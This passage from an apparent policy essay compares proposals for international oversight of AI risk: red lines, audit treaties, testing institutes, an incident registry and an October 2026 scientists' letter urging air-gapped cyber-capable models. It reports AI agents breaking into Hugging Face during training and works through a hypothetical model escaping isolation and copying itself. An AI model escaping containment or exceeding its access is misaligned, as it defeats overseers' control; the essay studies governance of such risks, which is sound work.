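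The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two campaign groups launched at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Possible red lines include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they thought it would put off most of the former heads of state.

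The campaign does not endorse any particular line, and some of its examples would be hard to test. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how fast defenders work, so a legal model could become illegal just because software companies had become slower at fixing flaws.

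*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits. An international network of government institutes could pause the work if it found the risks unacceptable.

The red lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the launch that the call would have little effect because of American opposition. It also noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed, although some of their senior staff had. At Bridgetown in late November 2026, Guterres was still asking governments for a general framework.

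| Design | Main proposers | Who appoints the scientists | Access to developers' systems | Speed | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | Suleyman and colleagues; Pouget and colleagues, for the yearly report | Left open in both proposals | Whatever companies choose to share | Months to a year | Governments may respond, but need not |
| Panel with approved summaries | Pouget and colleagues, for the UN report | On the climate model, governments nominate and elected scientists choose | Mostly published research | Several years | Governments accept the facts but have no duty to act |
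| Joint testing | The British and American governments | Each government hires its own | Direct, if the company and its government allow it | Weeks | The company may fix the problem |
| Inspection agency | The 2023 treaty letter; Ho and colleagues, as a possibility | The agency, under a board of member states | A legal right, in countries that join | Weeks to inspect, perhaps years to enforce | Member states decide on penalties |
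| Agreed thresholds | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*; *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Whoever runs the tests | Depends on who runs the tests | As fast as the tests | The developer must stop or add safeguards |

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a narrower proposal. On 13 October 2026 several hundred scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, while Arab 48 counted 406 names on the published list. They made three requests:

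- Developers should at first keep such models physically or logically cut off from outside networks, which engineers call air gapping.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting the models, and to keep a record of containment failures.
- Developers must report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

The letter cannot create this body or give it authority over any company. One signatory, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, compared the proposed registry with the study of air accidents, which lets the whole industry learn from one airline's crash. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations. The comparison is good, but air-accident investigators can examine the wreckage themselves, while an AI company holds nearly all the evidence of what its agents did.

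Yann LeCun did not sign the scientists' call. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his argument that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agreed, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's argument barely weakens the case for a registry, because engineers can learn from ordinary failures too.

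The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were still in training and testing when they broke in.

A registry would help researchers after an incident but would not stop one in progress. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends requiring developers to notify a national agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. The two ideas would work well together because a national agency has legal power over a company and an international body can pass the lessons on to everyone else.

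### What would happen to a dangerous finding?

Suppose governments have agreed that a model is too dangerous to release if it escapes from an isolated network and copies itself to outside computers in more than 20% of attempts. An American company tests an unreleased model 100 times, and the model succeeds 27 times.

Even this simple result is open to dispute. With 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%. The company could say that nobody has shown its model to be over the 20% limit. If testers made 400 attempts and the model succeeded at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 23% to 31%, and that defence would fail. Negotiators would therefore have to decide beforehand how many attempts to require, and whether developers must show that their models are below the limit or regulators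 must show that they are above it. The 100-attempt test would be enough to stop the release only under the first rule.

An independent panel would hear about the result only if the company or an employee made it public. The panel could then publish a brief within about two months, as the UN panel did after the Hugging Face break-in. But no government would have to respond, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

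A panel whose summaries need government approval would take longer. The result might appear in its next report, perhaps three years later, if American delegates did not object to the sentence describing it. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

National testing institutes could repeat the test within weeks if the company shared the model and the White House let foreign testers see it. They might persuade the company to add safeguards, but they could not stop a release, because companies share models under voluntary agreements.

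An inspection agency could demand entry if the United States had joined it, but it would have difficulty enforcing its rules. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its commitments, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, both have a veto there. The process can be slow even without a veto. Iranian exiles revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

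The finding would have the most effect under an agreed threshold, because the company would have to stop without any new negotiation. But the American government would still have to enforce the rule against an American company, and it might take the company's side in the dispute over the margin of error.

A threshold also needs someone with a right of access to the model to run the tests, and someone to revise the threshold when the tests go out of date. The most workable arrangement would probably combine the designs. National laws would give the institutes access, at least two institutes would repeat each important test, and a scientific panel would propose new limits that governments could adopt by vote, as they can for ozone.

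### Objections and replies

A scientific body that depends on companies for evidence would have a reason not to annoy them, so they could gain influence over it. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data, remove confidential details and pass the rest to scientists. This would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly panel with evidence and withhold it from a critical one.

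Governments can also gain too much influence. Britain alone wrote the procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*. These procedures commit to an open process except where government confidentiality or security classification prevents it (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). A permanent host funded by several countries would reduce this risk, but those countries might bring their political disputes into its work.

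The speed of AI development is a problem for every design except testing. Ho and colleagues admit that international bodies usually set standards slowly, and that a frontier model is outdated a year later. They suggest that small groups of countries with advanced AI could deal with urgent risks first. This would be faster, but countries left out at the start might be harder to bring in later.

Government approval can make scientists less candid. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the climate panel of being too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They propose keeping a separate independent report, which readers could compare with the approved one. Publishing dissents is a simpler remedy. When Ireland's representative found the tone of the 2024 interim safety report "excessively negative", the dissent was made public and did not delay the report.

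Most countries have nobody who can test a frontier model, so they would have to trust the few countries that do. Pouget and colleagues propose regional institutes that several countries could share. These would help a small country understand test results, but it would still have little influence over developers abroad. Even in Britain, the AI minister planned to argue in October 2026 that the country had to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI, according to LBC.

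Refusal by the leading powers is the hardest problem. LBC reports that President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". But Rozen writes in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that his opposition to binding requirements appears to be softening, since his task force now wants developers to report security incidents.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out that smaller countries negotiated a ban on landmines without the largest military powers. The comparison is not very encouraging, because a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does, while a country with no frontier AI developers changes almost nothing by promising to limit them. Ho and colleagues have a better answer, which is to give countries an incentive to take part. Members could share AI technology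 or computing power only with one another, or refuse imports of AI from countries that fail to meet the standards, much as states refuse flights from countries with poor air safety. That might persuade a middle-sized country to join, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, which most other countries rely on for their AI.

A final objection is that nobody elected the scientists. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, calls the climate panel's assessments "supposedly authoritative". A panel that only reports leaves the decision with politicians, so the objection applies mainly to thresholds, where a test result would create a duty without a new vote. Supporters can reply that elected governments would have chosen the threshold and its consequences in advance, as they do when a law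 requires officials to close a beach if bacteria exceed a limit.

That reply is less convincing when the duty is to stop a project worth billions of dollars. Governments could partly address the complaint by making the first pause automatic but short, perhaps 30 days, and letting ministers decide whether to extend it. Scientists would then have time to examine the model, and elected officials would still answer for the final decision.

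### Assessing every catastrophic risk together

Some proposals cover all catastrophic risks, including AI. In 2021 Guterres proposed that the UN publish a report on global risks every five years. Assessing the risks together lets experts compare dangers that are usually studied separately, and find preparations that help with several of them. Emergency food supplies, for example, would be useful after either a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. But volcano experts and AI experts share few methods, so one panel might have to compare a geological record with opinions about AI. The UN's first such report, published in 2025, relied heavily on a survey of more than a thousand people's views of the risks, which has the same weakness as the surveys of AI researchers.

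Guterres also set up a Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 and appointed seven outside scientists, including Bengio, to work with the chief scientists of UN agencies. The board writes short briefs, including one in 2025 on how to verify agreements about frontier AI. It can work quickly and cover many subjects, but it has no right to see secret information and its advice binds nobody. It also depends on the secretary-general's interest. Ban Ki-moon, the previous secretary-general, had a similar board from 2014 to 2016, and Guterres went without one for his first six years. His successor, who takes office in January 2027, could let this one lapse too.

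A national law can be more durable. The 2022 US law that defined existential risk also requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years and to report to Congress every ten years. The department must also plan how to protect civilians in a catastrophe, so the law requires it to act on the science, but only by preparing. RAND wrote the first assessment, which the department received in 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, but the AI chapter was out of date within months, and the law does not require another assessment until the 2030s.
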